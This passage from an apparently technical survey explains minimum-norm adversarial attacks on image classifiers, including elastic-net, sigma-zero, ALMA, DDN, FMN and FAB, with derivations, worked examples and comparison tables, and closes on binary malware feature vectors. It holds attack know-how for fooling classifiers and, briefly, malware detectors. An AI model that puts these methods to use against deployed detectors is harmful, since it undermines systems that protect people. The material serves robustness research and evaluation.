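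Plain gradient descent rarely sets a change to exactly zero. The slope of $|\delta_i|$ jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, so a step of fixed length goes past it. The elastic-net attack therefore splits each iteration in two. It takes an ordinary gradient step on the other two terms, which gives a provisional perturbation $v$. Then it accounts for the $L_1$ term exactly, by choosing for each coordinate the value $u$ that minimises

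$$\tfrac{1}{2}(u - v_i)^2 + \beta|u|.$$

If $u$ is positive, the derivative is $u - v_i + \beta$. This is zero at $u = v_i - \beta$, which is a valid solution only if $v_i > \beta$. The negative case is the mirror image, with the solution $u = v_i + \beta$ when $v_i < -\beta$. If $v_i$ lies between $-\beta$ and $\beta$, moving $u$ away from zero lowers the squared term at a rate of at most $|v_i|$ but raises the penalty at rate $\beta$. No such move pays off, so the minimum is exactly at zero. All three cases fit into one formula, called soft thresholding:

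$$u_i = \text{sign}(v_i) \cdot \max(|v_i| - \beta,\ 0).$$

For $v = (0.30,\ -0.12,\ 0.04)$ and $\beta = 0.1$, thresholding gives $(0.20,\ -0.02,\ 0)$. Replacing $\beta|u|$ with the squared penalty $\tfrac{1}{2}u^2$ instead halves every coordinate, giving $(0.15,\ -0.06,\ 0.02)$, and even repeated halving never makes a nonzero coordinate exactly zero. After thresholding, the attack clips each pixel to the box as usual.

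The published step uses the wrong threshold, which affects how to read the results. In the standard derivation, the threshold is $\beta$ times the step size $\alpha$, because a shorter gradient step should come with proportionally less shrinkage. Chen and colleagues subtract the full $\beta$. Their iteration therefore settles where the $L_1$ term has weight $\beta/\alpha$, which is 100 times the stated weight at their initial step size of 0.01. The ratio grows as the step size decays.

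This matters for Chen and colleagues' comparison with the tanh change of variables. They report that, with tanh, raising $\beta$ from 0 to 0.01 lowered the average $L_1$ distortion on MNIST only from 22.46 to 22.27, while the elastic-net attack reached 13.56. They attribute tanh's small drop to the difficulty of minimising a function with kinks by gradient steps. But the tanh version used the stated weight, so a fairer comparison is with the elastic-net attack at $\beta = 0.0001$, where its effective weight is at least 0.01. The elastic-net attack's distortion at that setting was 20.98, which removes most of the gap.

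The elastic-net attack achieves what it was designed for. The table compares it, at $\beta = 0.001$, with Carlini and Wagner's $L_2$ search and with an attack that takes ten sign steps. All three succeeded on every input with random targets. From the adversarial examples it found for each input, the elastic-net attack returned the one with the smallest $L_1$ distortion.

| Dataset | Search | Mean $L_1$ | Mean $L_2$ | Mean $L_\infty$ |
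|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini and Wagner, $L_2$ | 13.62 | 0.392 | 0.044 |
| CIFAR-10 | Elastic net | 6.07 | 0.613 | 0.170 |
| CIFAR-10 | Sign steps | 33.30 | 0.680 | 0.018 |
| ImageNet | Carlini and Wagner, $L_2$ | 232.2 | 0.705 | 0.030 |
| ImageNet | Elastic net | 40.9 | 1.598 | 0.293 |
| ImageNet | Sign steps | 864.2 | 2.079 | 0.010 |

Each search produces the smallest distortion in its own norm but does worse in the other two. On ImageNet, the elastic-net attack cuts the total change to about a sixth, but its largest single change is ten times as big. On CIFAR-10, the $L_1$ distortion was lowest at $\beta = 0.005$ and rose at larger values, which Chen and colleagues attribute to excessive shrinking.

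The sparser elastic-net perturbations also worked better on a different network. Chen and colleagues took adversarial examples for an ordinary MNIST network and tried them on a distilled one. Nearly 99% of the elastic-net examples succeeded at a confidence margin of 50, while the $L_2$ examples peaked at about 88%, at a margin of 40. Carlini and Wagner reported 100% for $L_2$ examples at a margin of 40 in their own test, so the size of the advantage may depend on the networks.

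### Counting changed pixels by elimination

A small $L_1$ norm tends to mean few changed pixels but does not guarantee it. Minimising the number of changed pixels directly is harder, because each pixel's contribution to the count jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as the pixel changes and is flat everywhere else.

Carlini and Wagner avoid differentiating the count by removing pixels one at a time:

1. Run the $L_2$ search, changing only pixels in an allowed set. At first, the set contains every pixel.
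2. At the adversarial example it finds, multiply each pixel's change $\delta_i$ by the gradient of the adversarial loss for that pixel, $g_i$. The size of the product estimates how much that pixel contributed.
3. Restore the pixel with the smallest contribution to its original value and remove it from the allowed set.
4. Repeat from the last solution until the $L_2$ search fails.

In the three-pixel example, the $L_2$ solution is $(-0.3,\ -0.2,\ -0.1)$ and the contributions are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, so the method drops the third pixel first. The next search changes the remaining two by −0.32 and −0.22, and the method drops the second pixel. The last search lowers the first pixel alone by 0.47. If that pixel starts at 0.4, however, darkening it to black lowers the score by at most 1.2, so the last search fails and the answer is two pixels.

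Both factors in the product are useful, since Carlini and Wagner found that removing the pixel with the smallest change, whatever its gradient, left 1.5 times as many changed pixels. Their printed rule picks the smallest signed product, but helpful changes have negative products, so this would remove the most useful pixel. They must mean the smallest magnitude. The procedure is greedy and never brings back a pixel it has removed, so it can miss a smaller set of changed pixels.

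Elimination still changed far fewer pixels than the search by Papernot and colleagues, which starts with no pixels and adds the most influential ones. For random targets on MNIST, elimination changed 16 pixels on average, while two versions of the older search changed 45 and 56. The older search was impractical to run on ImageNet because it considers pixels in pairs. Elimination succeeded on every ImageNet image, changing an average of 48 of the 89,401 pixels for untargeted searches, 410 for random targets and 5,200 for the hardest targets.

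### σ-zero and the smooth count

Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count with a smooth function that gradient descent can use:

$$\hat{\ell}_0(\delta) = \sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}.$$

Each term is 0 for an unchanged pixel and approaches 1 as the change grows. The constant $\sigma$ sets how quickly the term approaches 1, and the table uses their value, $\sigma = 0.001$. The slope is the rate at which the term rises with the change, so it measures how strongly the term pulls the pixel back towards its original value.

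| Change | Counts as | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.996 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 1.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 16.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 2.0 |

Once a pixel has changed by 0.5, changing it further adds almost nothing to the distortion term, whereas the term strongly pushes a change of 0.01 toward zero. This is roughly how a count of changed pixels should behave. But the term's slope approaches zero as the change does, as with the squared $L_2$ norm, so very small changes remain.

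The attack divides the smooth count by the number of inputs, $d$, and adds it to an adversarial loss. The loss is the logit margin with a floor of zero, plus 1 as long as the label is correct. Since the divided count is always below 1, every adversarial example has a lower objective than every correctly classified input. The extra 1 has no gradient, however, so it does not affect the steps. Cinà and colleagues emphasise that the objective has no weight to tune. Multiplying it by $d$ shows that it does have a weight, fixed at $c = d$, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. A threshold $\tau$ takes over the job of balancing success against sparsity. Each iteration works as follows:

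1. Compute the gradient of the objective and divide it by its largest absolute entry.
2. Take a step against it and clip the result to the box. The step size starts at 1 and falls during the run.
3. Set every change smaller than $\tau$ to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3.
4. If the input is now misclassified, raise $\tau$ by 0.01 times the step size. Otherwise, lower it by the same amount.
5. Save the perturbation if it succeeds with fewer changes than any before it.

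With a threshold of 0.1, step 3 turns $(0.30,\ -0.12,\ 0.04)$ into $(0.30,\ -0.12,\ 0)$. Soft thresholding would also shrink the first two changes, which lowers the $L_1$ norm but not the number of changed pixels. A pixel that changes less contributes less to the misclassification, so other pixels have to contribute more.

Cinà and colleagues ran σ-zero for 1,000 steps with the same settings on 18 networks. The table gives the median number of changed inputs for five of them. Each colour value of a pixel counts separately, whereas Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once however many of its colours change. Images the network already gets wrong count as zero. The "boundary" column gives results for an attack that starts from a misclassified image and follows the decision boundary towards the original.

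| Network | Elastic net | Fast minimum-norm | Boundary | σ-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, defended | 49 | 29 | 19 | 16 |
| CIFAR-10, defended against $L_\infty$ | 90 | 26 | 16 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10, defended against $L_1$ | 800 | 52 | 34 | 32 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 460 | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| ImageNet, defended against $L_\infty$ | 572 | 58 | 31 | 23 |

The elastic-net column shows that the $L_1$ norm tracks the count only loosely. The boundary attack comes closest to σ-zero but is far slower on ImageNet.

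σ-zero's lead over attacks with a fixed limit on the number of changes is less consistent than Cinà and colleagues suggest. They report that σ-zero won in 17 of 18 configurations, but at a limit of 24 inputs, their tables show a rival attack ahead by less than one percentage point on five of the 12 MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. On three of those five, a random search that uses no gradients did better than σ-zero.

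They also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Without the threshold, σ-zero changed about 3,070 of the 3,072 inputs on a defended CIFAR-10 network, so the smooth count does not produce sparse perturbations by itself. With the threshold fixed at 0.3, the median number of changed inputs was 32, the same as with the adaptive threshold. Adapting the threshold slightly raised the success rate at a limit of 50 changed inputs, from 71.7% to 73.0%. Its main benefit seems to be that the threshold's starting value hardly matters.

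### What people notice

Norms measure changes in pixel values, which can differ greatly from the changes a person sees. Suppose an MNIST image shows the digit 1 as a white line, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall. Moving the line one pixel to the right changes 40 pixels by the full range. The $L_2$ distortion is 6.3, over three times the 1.76 that Carlini and Wagner needed on average to change a label, but a person would still call it the same image. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) makes this point about small shifts and rotations, and adds that removing a few important edges can change what people see even when the distance in the norm is small. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, also question norms as a measure of similarity, and *Perception-in-the-Loop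 Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes closeness in a norm as neither necessary nor sufficient for similarity.

The penalised objective works with any differentiable distance, so it can use one based on human vision. CIEDE2000 is a formula for the perceived difference between two colours, which manufacturers use to check displays and printed materials. According to Rony and colleagues, a difference below 1 is generally imperceptible, one between 2 and 10 is visible at a glance, and above 10 the colours are simply different. For a whole image, the search accumulates the differences over all pixels.

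In *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2019) put the CIEDE2000 colour difference into Carlini and Wagner's objective. In the supplementary material to their paper (2020), they report that the total colour difference fell from 54.17 to 33.00 while the $L_2$ distortion rose from 0.41 to 0.56. The perturbations were therefore larger in pixel values but should have been harder to see. These figures need some caution, because Rony and colleagues later found errors in the group's CIEDE2000 code that made its values and gradients wrong. With corrected code, the same kind of search reached a typical median total colour difference of 0.93 on CIFAR-10. A total below 1 means that the colour difference at every pixel is also below 1.

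CIEDE2000 is also awkward to minimise because it is not convex. *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) therefore uses the older CIELAB distance, the straight-line distance between points in a colour space designed to match human vision.

Colour formulas compare images pixel by pixel and ignore shapes and textures. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) instead runs both images through a neural network, often AlexNet, and measures the distance between the resulting features. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) showed people images from seven attacks and found that LPIPS distance correlated well with how noticeable the changes were.

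An earlier study was less encouraging. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) found no measure that matched the point at which people just notice a change. It tested measures including pixel norms, a structural similarity index and distances between a network's internal representations. The best was the $L_3$ norm, which few attacks use, and even its results varied a lot. The two findings are compatible, since a measure can rank attacks correctly on average and still fail to predict when a particular change becomes visible. LPIPS is also itself a neural network, so a search that minimises it as a distortion term might exploit its errors and find visible changes that score as small. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) investigates the converse, whether changes too faint to see can overturn its results.

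For malware, appearance is irrelevant, but the altered file has to remain malware, as Carlini and Wagner put it. None of these distances measures whether it does. On a binary feature vector, the $L_0$, $L_1$ and squared $L_2$ norms of the change all equal the Hamming distance. That distance is the same for removing a system call that an app depends on as for adding a permission that it never uses, though only the removal is likely to break the app.

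## Methods that adjust or replace the weight during the search

Bisection over the weight $c$ uses only whether each run changed the label. A run that stops just short of the decision boundary therefore leads to the same next weight as one that barely leaves the original input. Later methods balance distortion against adversarial loss within a single run. Some update the weight as a second variable alongside the perturbation. Others drop the distortion term and control the size of the perturbation directly.

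### The weight as a Lagrange multiplier

For the linear classifier with score $s = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 1.5$, a weight of 0.16 is just enough to bring the input $(0.5,\ 0.5)$ to the boundary, and this threshold is also the constraint's Lagrange multiplier. A multiplier method can find it without bisection. It minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + \mu \cdot s(x+\delta)$$

for the current multiplier $\mu$, then adds a fixed fraction of the remaining score to $\mu$. The multiplier does the job of $c$. There is no cut-off at zero, so a perturbation that goes too far has a negative score, which lowers the multiplier again.

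For a given $\mu$, the minimiser leaves a score of $2 - 12.5\mu$. Starting from zero and adding 0.04 times the remaining score gives:

| Round | $\mu$ | Score left | Next $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.125 | 0.155 |

Each update halves the gap between the multiplier and 0.16, but this rate depends on the fraction, which the user has to choose. With a fraction of 0.08, the multiplier would reach 0.16 in one update, and with 0.16 it would swing between 0 and 0.32 forever if the box did not interfere. If the logits were multiplied by 10, the fraction would have to be 100 times smaller. On a network, choosing the fraction could be as hard as choosing $c$.

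The augmented Lagrangian method reduces this difficulty by adding a squared penalty:

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + \mu \cdot s(x+\delta) + \tfrac{\rho}{2}\, s(x+\delta)^2.$$

After each minimisation, the method adds $\rho$ times the remaining score to the multiplier $\mu$. With $\rho = 1$, $\mu$ in the example goes from 0 to 0.148 and then 0.159, while the remaining score falls to 0.148 and then 0.011. Any positive $\rho$ works here, and a larger one works faster. A squared penalty alone would need about 14 times the weight to bring the score down to 0.011, which would make the problem much worse conditioned.

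The squared term also helps when the problem is not convex. Without it, no fixed multiplier solves the earlier problem of minimising $\cos x$ subject to $\sin x \le 0.5$. With it, the solution becomes a local minimum when the multiplier has its correct value, 0.58, and $\rho$ is above about 1.54.

### ALMA

Rony and colleagues built their augmented Lagrangian attack, ALMA, on this idea. Two earlier attacks had also used multipliers, but only to keep two copies of the perturbation equal, and they handled misclassification with Carlini and Wagner's ordinary penalty.

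The textbook method alternates between minimising over the perturbation and updating the multiplier. Rony and colleagues found this too slow for an attack limited to a few hundred steps, and it also needs a rule for ending each minimisation. ALMA instead updates both at every step:

1. Run the current input through the network and compute $h$, the difference-of-logits ratio, which is negative once the label is wrong.
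2. Compute the slope of a penalty function $P$ at $h$, and move the multiplier $\mu$ part of the way towards that slope.
3. Take a gradient step on the distortion plus $P$, and clip the result to the box.
4. Every ten steps, check for progress. If the search has found no adversarial example and $h$ has not fallen by at least 5% since the last check, multiply $\rho$ by 1.2.
5. At the end, return the closest adversarial example from any step.

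The penalty function is

$$P(h) = \begin{cases} \mu h + \mu\rho h^2 + \tfrac{1}{6}\rho^2 h^3 & \text{if } h \ge 0,\\[2pt] \dfrac{\mu h}{1-\rho h} & \text{if } h < 0. \end{cases}$$

The slope of the penalty function is $\mu + 2\mu\rho h + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2h^2$ on the correctly classified side and $\mu/(1-\rho h)^2$ on the other. At the boundary the slope equals $\mu$, so the multiplier doesn't change. Both $\mu$ and $\rho$ start at 1. With those values, the logits $(5, 2, 1)$ give $h = 0.75$ and a slope of 2.78, which raises the multiplier. At $h = -0.25$ the slope is 0.64, which lowers it.

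ALMA moves the multiplier only part of the way to its new value at each step because replacing it fully makes it unstable. If $h$ stayed at 0.75 for ten steps, full replacement would push the multiplier above 11,000, and the penalty would then outweigh the distortion term and carry the input far past the boundary. In runs of 1,000 steps, ALMA keeps 90% of the old multiplier and adds 10% of the slope, so the same ten steps raise it only to 4.6. On one MNIST image, this smoothing cut the final $L_2$ distortion from 2.13 to 1.71. Smoothing also slows the multiplier's response, so for runs of 100 steps Rony and colleagues keep only half of the old value.

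ALMA raises the second parameter, $\rho$, when a search gets stuck. This makes the search more likely to find an adversarial example, but the example tends to be farther from the original. That tradeoff affected the choice of penalty function. A general comparison had found another function more robust than $P$, but its slope is gentler. When ALMA used that function, the multiplier rose too slowly for the search to find an adversarial example by the next check, so ALMA raised $\rho$.

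Because $h$ does not depend on the scale of the logits, the same starting values can be used for every network. In their experiments, Rony and colleagues changed only the smoothing, which they set for each number of steps, and the length of the first step, which they set for each distance function.

### Primal-dual attacks

*PDPGD* (Matyasko and Chau, 2021) describes the search as a two-player game. The first player chooses the perturbation to minimise a weighted sum of its norm and an adversarial loss, and the second sets the weight on the loss. Because the first player needs gradients, it uses a smooth loss, $\log(1+e^m)$, where $m$ is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit. The second player uses the predicted label instead, raising the weight while the label is correct and lowering it once the label is wrong.

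Like cross-entropy, this loss keeps falling after the input crosses the decision boundary, but the weight decreases at every step where the input is misclassified, so the distortion term pulls the input back towards the original. Because the players optimise different functions, the game is not zero-sum, and the theory provides only a weaker kind of equilibrium than usual.

The attack updates the logarithm of the weight, so each update multiplies the weight by a positive factor and can never make it negative. If each update changes the logarithm by 0.1, it multiplies or divides the weight by about 1.1. Raising the weight from 0.01 to the threshold of 0.16 then takes 28 updates, and covering the 65,536-fold range of best weights on MNIST takes 111, which fits within the attack's 500 steps. Like ALMA, the attack smooths the weight with a moving average.

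Matyasko and Chau call the basic version, which differentiates the norm, primal-dual gradient descent (PDGD). It works poorly for norms with kinks and not at all for $L_0$. Their second version, primal-dual proximal gradient descent (PDPGD), takes a gradient step on the adversarial loss alone and then applies a proximal operator, which accounts for the norm exactly. Soft thresholding, the second half of each step in the elastic-net attack, is the proximal operator of the $L_1$ norm. The table applies the operators for four norms to the perturbation $(0.30,\ -0.12,\ 0.04)$, with a shrinkage of 0.04 (the step size times the relative weight of the norm).

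| Norm | Effect of the operator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ | moves every change towards zero by 0.04 | (0.26, −0.08, 0) |
| $L_2$ | shortens the whole vector by 0.04 | (0.263, −0.105, 0.035) |
| $L_\infty$ | trims the largest changes by 0.04 in total | (0.26, −0.12, 0.04) |
| $L_0$ | deletes changes smaller than $\sqrt{2 \times 0.04} \approx 0.28$ | (0.30, 0, 0) |

The $L_\infty$ operator prevents the cycling that Carlini and Wagner encountered with that norm. A shrinkage of 0.05 simultaneously lowers the two pixels with changes of 0.50 and 0.49 to 0.47.

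The $L_0$ operator is less satisfactory because it resets small changes to zero at every step, so a new pixel can enter the perturbation only if a single step carries it over the threshold. Matyasko and Chau also tried gentler substitutes for the count of changed pixels. Scionis and colleagues use one of these instead of the $L_0$ operator because it gives sparser perturbations.

Matyasko and Chau report that their attacks beat the best existing ones under all four norms on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet. For each model, they tuned both their own attacks and the competing ones. For their own, they chose the learning rate from three values but did not need to search over weights.

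### Changing the permitted size

Another approach removes the weight and instead adjusts the distortion limit of a fixed-budget attack. The decoupled direction and norm (DDN) attack, by Rony and colleagues, changes this limit at every step. It takes a step of fixed length against the gradient of the adversarial loss, then rescales the whole perturbation to a set size. The next size is 5% smaller if the current input is already misclassified and 5% larger otherwise.

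Take the linear classifier again, and suppose the search has found a poor adversarial example by lowering only the second pixel, by 0.5. The shortest perturbation has length 0.4 and direction $(-0.6,\ -0.8)$. With gradient steps of length 0.1, DDN continues as follows:

| Iteration | Size | Perturbation | Score | Label wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.500 | (0, −0.500) | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 0.475 | (−0.049, −0.472) | −0.037 | yes |
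| 2 | 0.451 | (−0.087, −0.443) | −0.033 | yes |
| 3 | 0.429 | (−0.116, −0.413) | 0.001 | no |
| 4 | 0.450 | (−0.152, −0.424) | −0.150 | yes |
| 5 | 0.428 | (−0.166, −0.394) | −0.074 | yes |

In the first iteration, the gradient step gives $(-0.06,\ -0.58)$, which has length 0.583, and rescaling shortens it to 0.475. The third iteration falls just short of the boundary, so the length increases again. Meanwhile the direction keeps turning towards the best one, and by the fifth iteration a length of 0.428 is enough to reach the boundary.

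Once the direction is right, the size moves back and forth across the boundary. One increase and one decrease multiply it by $1.05 \times 0.95 = 0.9975$, so the sizes tried drift slowly downwards, which makes the search finer than its 5% steps. The choice of 5% is based on how computers store images. Starting from 1, a hundred reductions of 5% bring the size down to about 0.006, which is small enough to find an adversarial example that changes one pixel by a single grey level, if one exists.

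DDN succeeded on every MNIST image in 100 steps, with a mean distortion of 1.46, slightly above the 1.40 of Carlini and Wagner's full search. 100 steps were also always enough for the hardest target of each MNIST image, where the search with one fixed weight had mostly failed. On ImageNet, DDN's distortion was 0.38, compared with 0.47 for Carlini and Wagner's search. DDN took ten minutes instead of 35 hours but failed on 0.4% of the images. It used the same settings on all three datasets.

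### FMN and the minimum-norm version of Auto-PGD

DDN works only for the $L_2$ norm. The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), from *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extends the idea to the $L_0$, $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ norms. FMN treats the size as an upper limit, so it only shortens perturbations that exceed it. DDN also lengthens shorter ones, which restricts the search, particularly under sparse norms.

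FMN also estimates the first limit itself, so the user doesn't have to guess a starting size. Until it finds an adversarial example, it sets the limit to the length of the current perturbation plus the distance to the boundary that a linear approximation predicts. For the linear classifier, a score of 2 and a gradient of length 5 give a distance of $2/5 = 0.4$. Under the $L_\infty$ norm, the divisor is the sum of the absolute gradient entries, so the estimate is $2/7 \approx 0.29$. Both distances are exact for this classifier, but on a network the estimate is only approximate. After the first success, FMN shrinks and enlarges the limit as DDN does, but by a percentage that falls during the run, so the oscillation gets smaller.

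The FMN experiments measured how much each attack depends on tuning. The table gives median $L_2$ distortions after 1,000 queries on an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained on adversarial examples. The next subsection explains FAB, a boundary-following attack.

| Attack | Best settings for each image | Same settings for all images |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 4.22 | 5.15 |
| DDN | 1.71 | 2.01 |
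| FAB | 1.36 | 1.59 |
| FMN | 1.23 | 1.42 |

Carlini and Wagner's search tried nine weights with at most 250 steps each, so this comparison tests it on short searches, where it is weakest. FMN also came within 10% of its final answer sooner, after 94 queries on this network, compared with 799 for Carlini and Wagner's search.

FMN is less reliable when it starts from the original image. In Rony and colleagues' later tests on an undefended MNIST network, FMN found adversarial examples for only 82% of the images in 100 steps and 97% in 1,000, while DDN reached 100% in both cases. The original FMN experiments probably did not show this weakness because they also ran the attack from an input that was already misclassified and kept the better result, which guarantees some adversarial example for every image. Networks with flat regions around the original images also seem to slow FMN's first steps.

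Scionis and colleagues applied the same idea to Auto-PGD, one of the strongest fixed-budget attacks under the $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ norms. Their version, APGD<sub>min</sub>, searches for a small perturbation in one run:

1. Estimate the first limit from the linear approximation, as in FMN.
2. Take Auto-PGD's usual projected step within the current limit.
3. If the input is misclassified, record it if it is the closest so far and shrink the limit. If not, enlarge the limit. These changes get smaller during the run.
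4. Scale the step size by the same factor as the limit.
5. At Auto-PGD's checkpoints, halve the step size and restart from the best adversarial example.

The fourth operation keeps the step size in proportion to the limit. If the limit halved and the step size did not, each step would be twice as long relative to the space left to search. The $L_1$ version still projects exactly onto the intersection of the ball and the box. Scionis and colleagues' current attack ensembles use APGD<sub>min</sub> for all three norms it supports.

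### Following the boundary

Once DDN and FMN have an adversarial example, they use only the direction of the gradient and the current label. The logit gap and the length of the gradient indicate how far away the boundary is. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) presents the fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), which uses this information at every step. FAB approximates the boundary near the current input with a plane for each wrong class and picks the closest plane. It then finds the point on that plane nearest to the current input and the point nearest to the original input. The next input is a weighted average of these two points, pushed slightly beyond the plane to help it cross the real boundary.

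The point on the plane nearest the current input is the safer choice, because the plane is accurate only near that input. The point nearest the original input keeps the search from moving too far from the original. FAB combines the two, giving the second point a share equal to the current input's distance from the plane divided by the sum of both inputs' distances, up to a maximum. This share shrinks as the current input gets closer to the plane.

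Whenever the new input is misclassified, FAB moves it 10% of the way back towards the original and continues from there. In the earlier poor adversarial example, where the second pixel is lowered by 0.5, this backward step reduces the change to 0.45. The input is now 0.04 from the boundary and the original is 0.4 from it, so the share is $0.04/0.44$, or about 9%. The average of the two projections is $(0.456,\ 0.033)$, which is 0.469 from the original. Projecting only the current input would have given a distance of 0.483. These figures leave out the small push beyond the plane. At the end of the run, FAB tries three more times to find a closer crossing on the line between the best adversarial example and the original.

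FAB has no step size, and Croce and Hein prove that multiplying all the logits by a positive constant does not change its output. The constant scales the logit gap and its gradient by the same factor, so the estimated distance stays the same. FAB is slow when there are many classes because it needs a separate gradient for each one. On MNIST, 100 iterations take 1,000 backward passes, and on ImageNet, Rony and colleagues had to use a targeted version.

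Boundary projection, an attack by Zhang and colleagues, first takes normalised gradient steps of increasing length until the label changes, without trying to minimise the distortion. While the input is misclassified, the attack then moves it only at right angles to the gradient of the adversarial loss. To a first approximation this leaves the loss unchanged, so the input moves towards the original along the boundary without crossing it. If the label becomes correct again, the attack allows slightly more distortion and steps straight back across the boundary.

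On the linear classifier, the approximation is exact. Starting from the same adversarial example and reducing the distortion by 5%, boundary projection moves to $(0.465,\ 0.026)$, which is on the boundary and 0.475 from the original. It can repeat this until the distortion reaches 0.4, without failing as DDN does on its third iteration. A network's boundary is curved, so the reductions get smaller as the run continues. Zhang and colleagues report that 20 iterations of boundary projection on ImageNet gave less distortion than 100 iterations of DDN, even after rounding the pixels to whole grey levels.

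### ALMA against the older search

Rony and colleagues compared ALMA with Carlini and Wagner's search and with attacks designed for particular norms. On MNIST under the $L_2$ norm, they report that ALMA succeeded on 100% of the inputs with 1,000 forward passes, and Carlini and Wagner's search on 40% with about 8,600. The 40% is a geometric mean over four networks, which a single low value can reduce sharply. Carlini and Wagner's search succeeded on nearly every input for three of the networks and on 2.6% for the fourth, CROWN-IBP, which was trained for provable robustness. The arithmetic mean would be 76%. The table gives the median distortion for each network, with 1,000 steps for DDN, FMN, FAB and ALMA.

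| Search | Undefended | Trained against $L_2$ | Trained against $L_\infty$ | CROWN-IBP | Success on CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 9 × 1,000 | 1.35 | 2.76 | 3.32 | none | 2.6% |
| DDN | 1.37 | 2.66 | 1.91 | 0.97 | 99.3% |
| FMN | 1.39 | 2.67 | 1.99 | 1.34 | 89.1% |
| FAB | 1.36 | 2.71 | 1.74 | 3.34 | 99.98% |
| Auto-PGD with bisection over the budget | 1.31 | 2.58 | 3.36 | 3.57 | 99.9% |
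| ALMA | 1.32 | 2.59 | 1.55 | 1.26 | 100% |

Carlini and Wagner's search finds a median distortion within 7% of ALMA's on the first two networks and does much worse on the other two. Running ten times as many steps lowered its median on the third network from 3.32 to 2.28 but made no difference on CROWN-IBP. Half of the inputs to CROWN-IBP have an adversarial example within an $L_2$ distance of 0.97, but anyone who tested it with this search alone would have thought it almost immune to $L_2$ perturbations.

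DDN found those examples. Rony and colleagues write that only Auto-PGD beats ALMA, slightly, on the first two networks, but DDN's median on CROWN-IBP is also clearly lower than ALMA's. ALMA's advantage is consistency. It was the only attack to succeed on every input for all four networks, and its results were never far from the best.

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the older search succeeded on almost every input, so the methods are compared on distortion and computation. The table gives geometric means of the medians over three networks per dataset. "Penalty search" means the elastic-net attack for $L_1$ and Carlini and Wagner's search for the other norms, with its distance measure changed where necessary.

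| Distance | CIFAR-10, penalty search | CIFAR-10, ALMA | ImageNet, penalty search | ImageNet, ALMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ | 5.44 | 3.69 | 12.83 | 12.10 |
| $L_2$ | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| CIEDE2000 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 1.39 | 0.63 |
| LPIPS | 0.0047 | 0.0060 | 0.0207 | 0.0113 |

ALMA used 1,000 forward passes in every comparison, while the penalty searches used between about 3,800 and 8,000. On CIFAR-10, ALMA reduced $L_2$ distortion by only 5%, so its main benefit is speed. With 100 steps, it matched the older search's distortion of 0.40 with about an eightieth of the computation. Its $L_1$ result on ImageNet is less reliable than the average suggests, because on the network trained against $L_\infty$ perturbations its median distortion was 10.33, compared with 6.29 for the elastic-net attack.

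### Where the penalty search still holds up

The older search, ALMA and the basic primal-dual attack, PDGD, work with any distance whose gradient can be computed, including a neural-network distance such as LPIPS. DDN, FMN and APGD<sub>min</sub> need a way to shorten a perturbation to a given size, PDPGD needs a proximal operator, and FAB needs a projection onto a plane. These operations have simple formulas for the common norms but not for distances like LPIPS. ALMA, however, needs a rough estimate of the expected distortion to set its first step. With only two classes, it would also have to use the plain logit difference, and its multiplier would then depend on the scale of the logits again.

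LPIPS is also the distance on which the penalty search did best relative to ALMA. The medians for the individual networks show a different pattern from the averages above, which suggest that the penalty search did better than ALMA on CIFAR-10 and worse on ImageNet.

| Network | Penalty search | ALMA |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 0.0032 | 0.0012 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against $L_\infty$ | 0.0050 | 0.0101 |
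| CIFAR-10, trained against $L_2$ | 0.0064 | 0.0182 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 0.0239 | 0.0024 |
| ImageNet, trained against $L_2$ | 0.0222 | 0.0290 |
| ImageNet, trained against $L_\infty$ | 0.0168 | 0.0211 |

The penalty search found closer adversarial examples on all four defended networks, while ALMA found closer ones on both undefended networks. ALMA has the better ImageNet average because of its tenfold advantage on the undefended ImageNet network.

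Part of the difference may come from the number of steps. On the CIFAR-10 network trained against $L_\infty$ perturbations, ALMA's median fell from 0.0676 with 100 steps to 0.0101 with 1,000, and more steps might have lowered it further. The penalty search used about 8,000 forward passes on the same network, and Rony and colleagues did not run ALMA for that long.

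## Binary features and the problem of rounding

The searches described so far take small steps, but an entry in a malware detector's feature vector can only be 0 or 1. A search can use the gradient to choose which features to flip, though a flip is a much larger change than the gradient can reliably predict. It can also treat the entries as continuous and round the result, but the rounded vector may no longer fool the detector.

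### Feature vectors and Hamming distance

Each entry in a Drebin-style vector records whether an Android app has a given feature. More than half of the 545,333 features are network addresses, most of which appear in only one app. The loosest frequency filter that Grosse and colleagues tried removed two thirds of all features. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi keep only the 10,000 most frequent.

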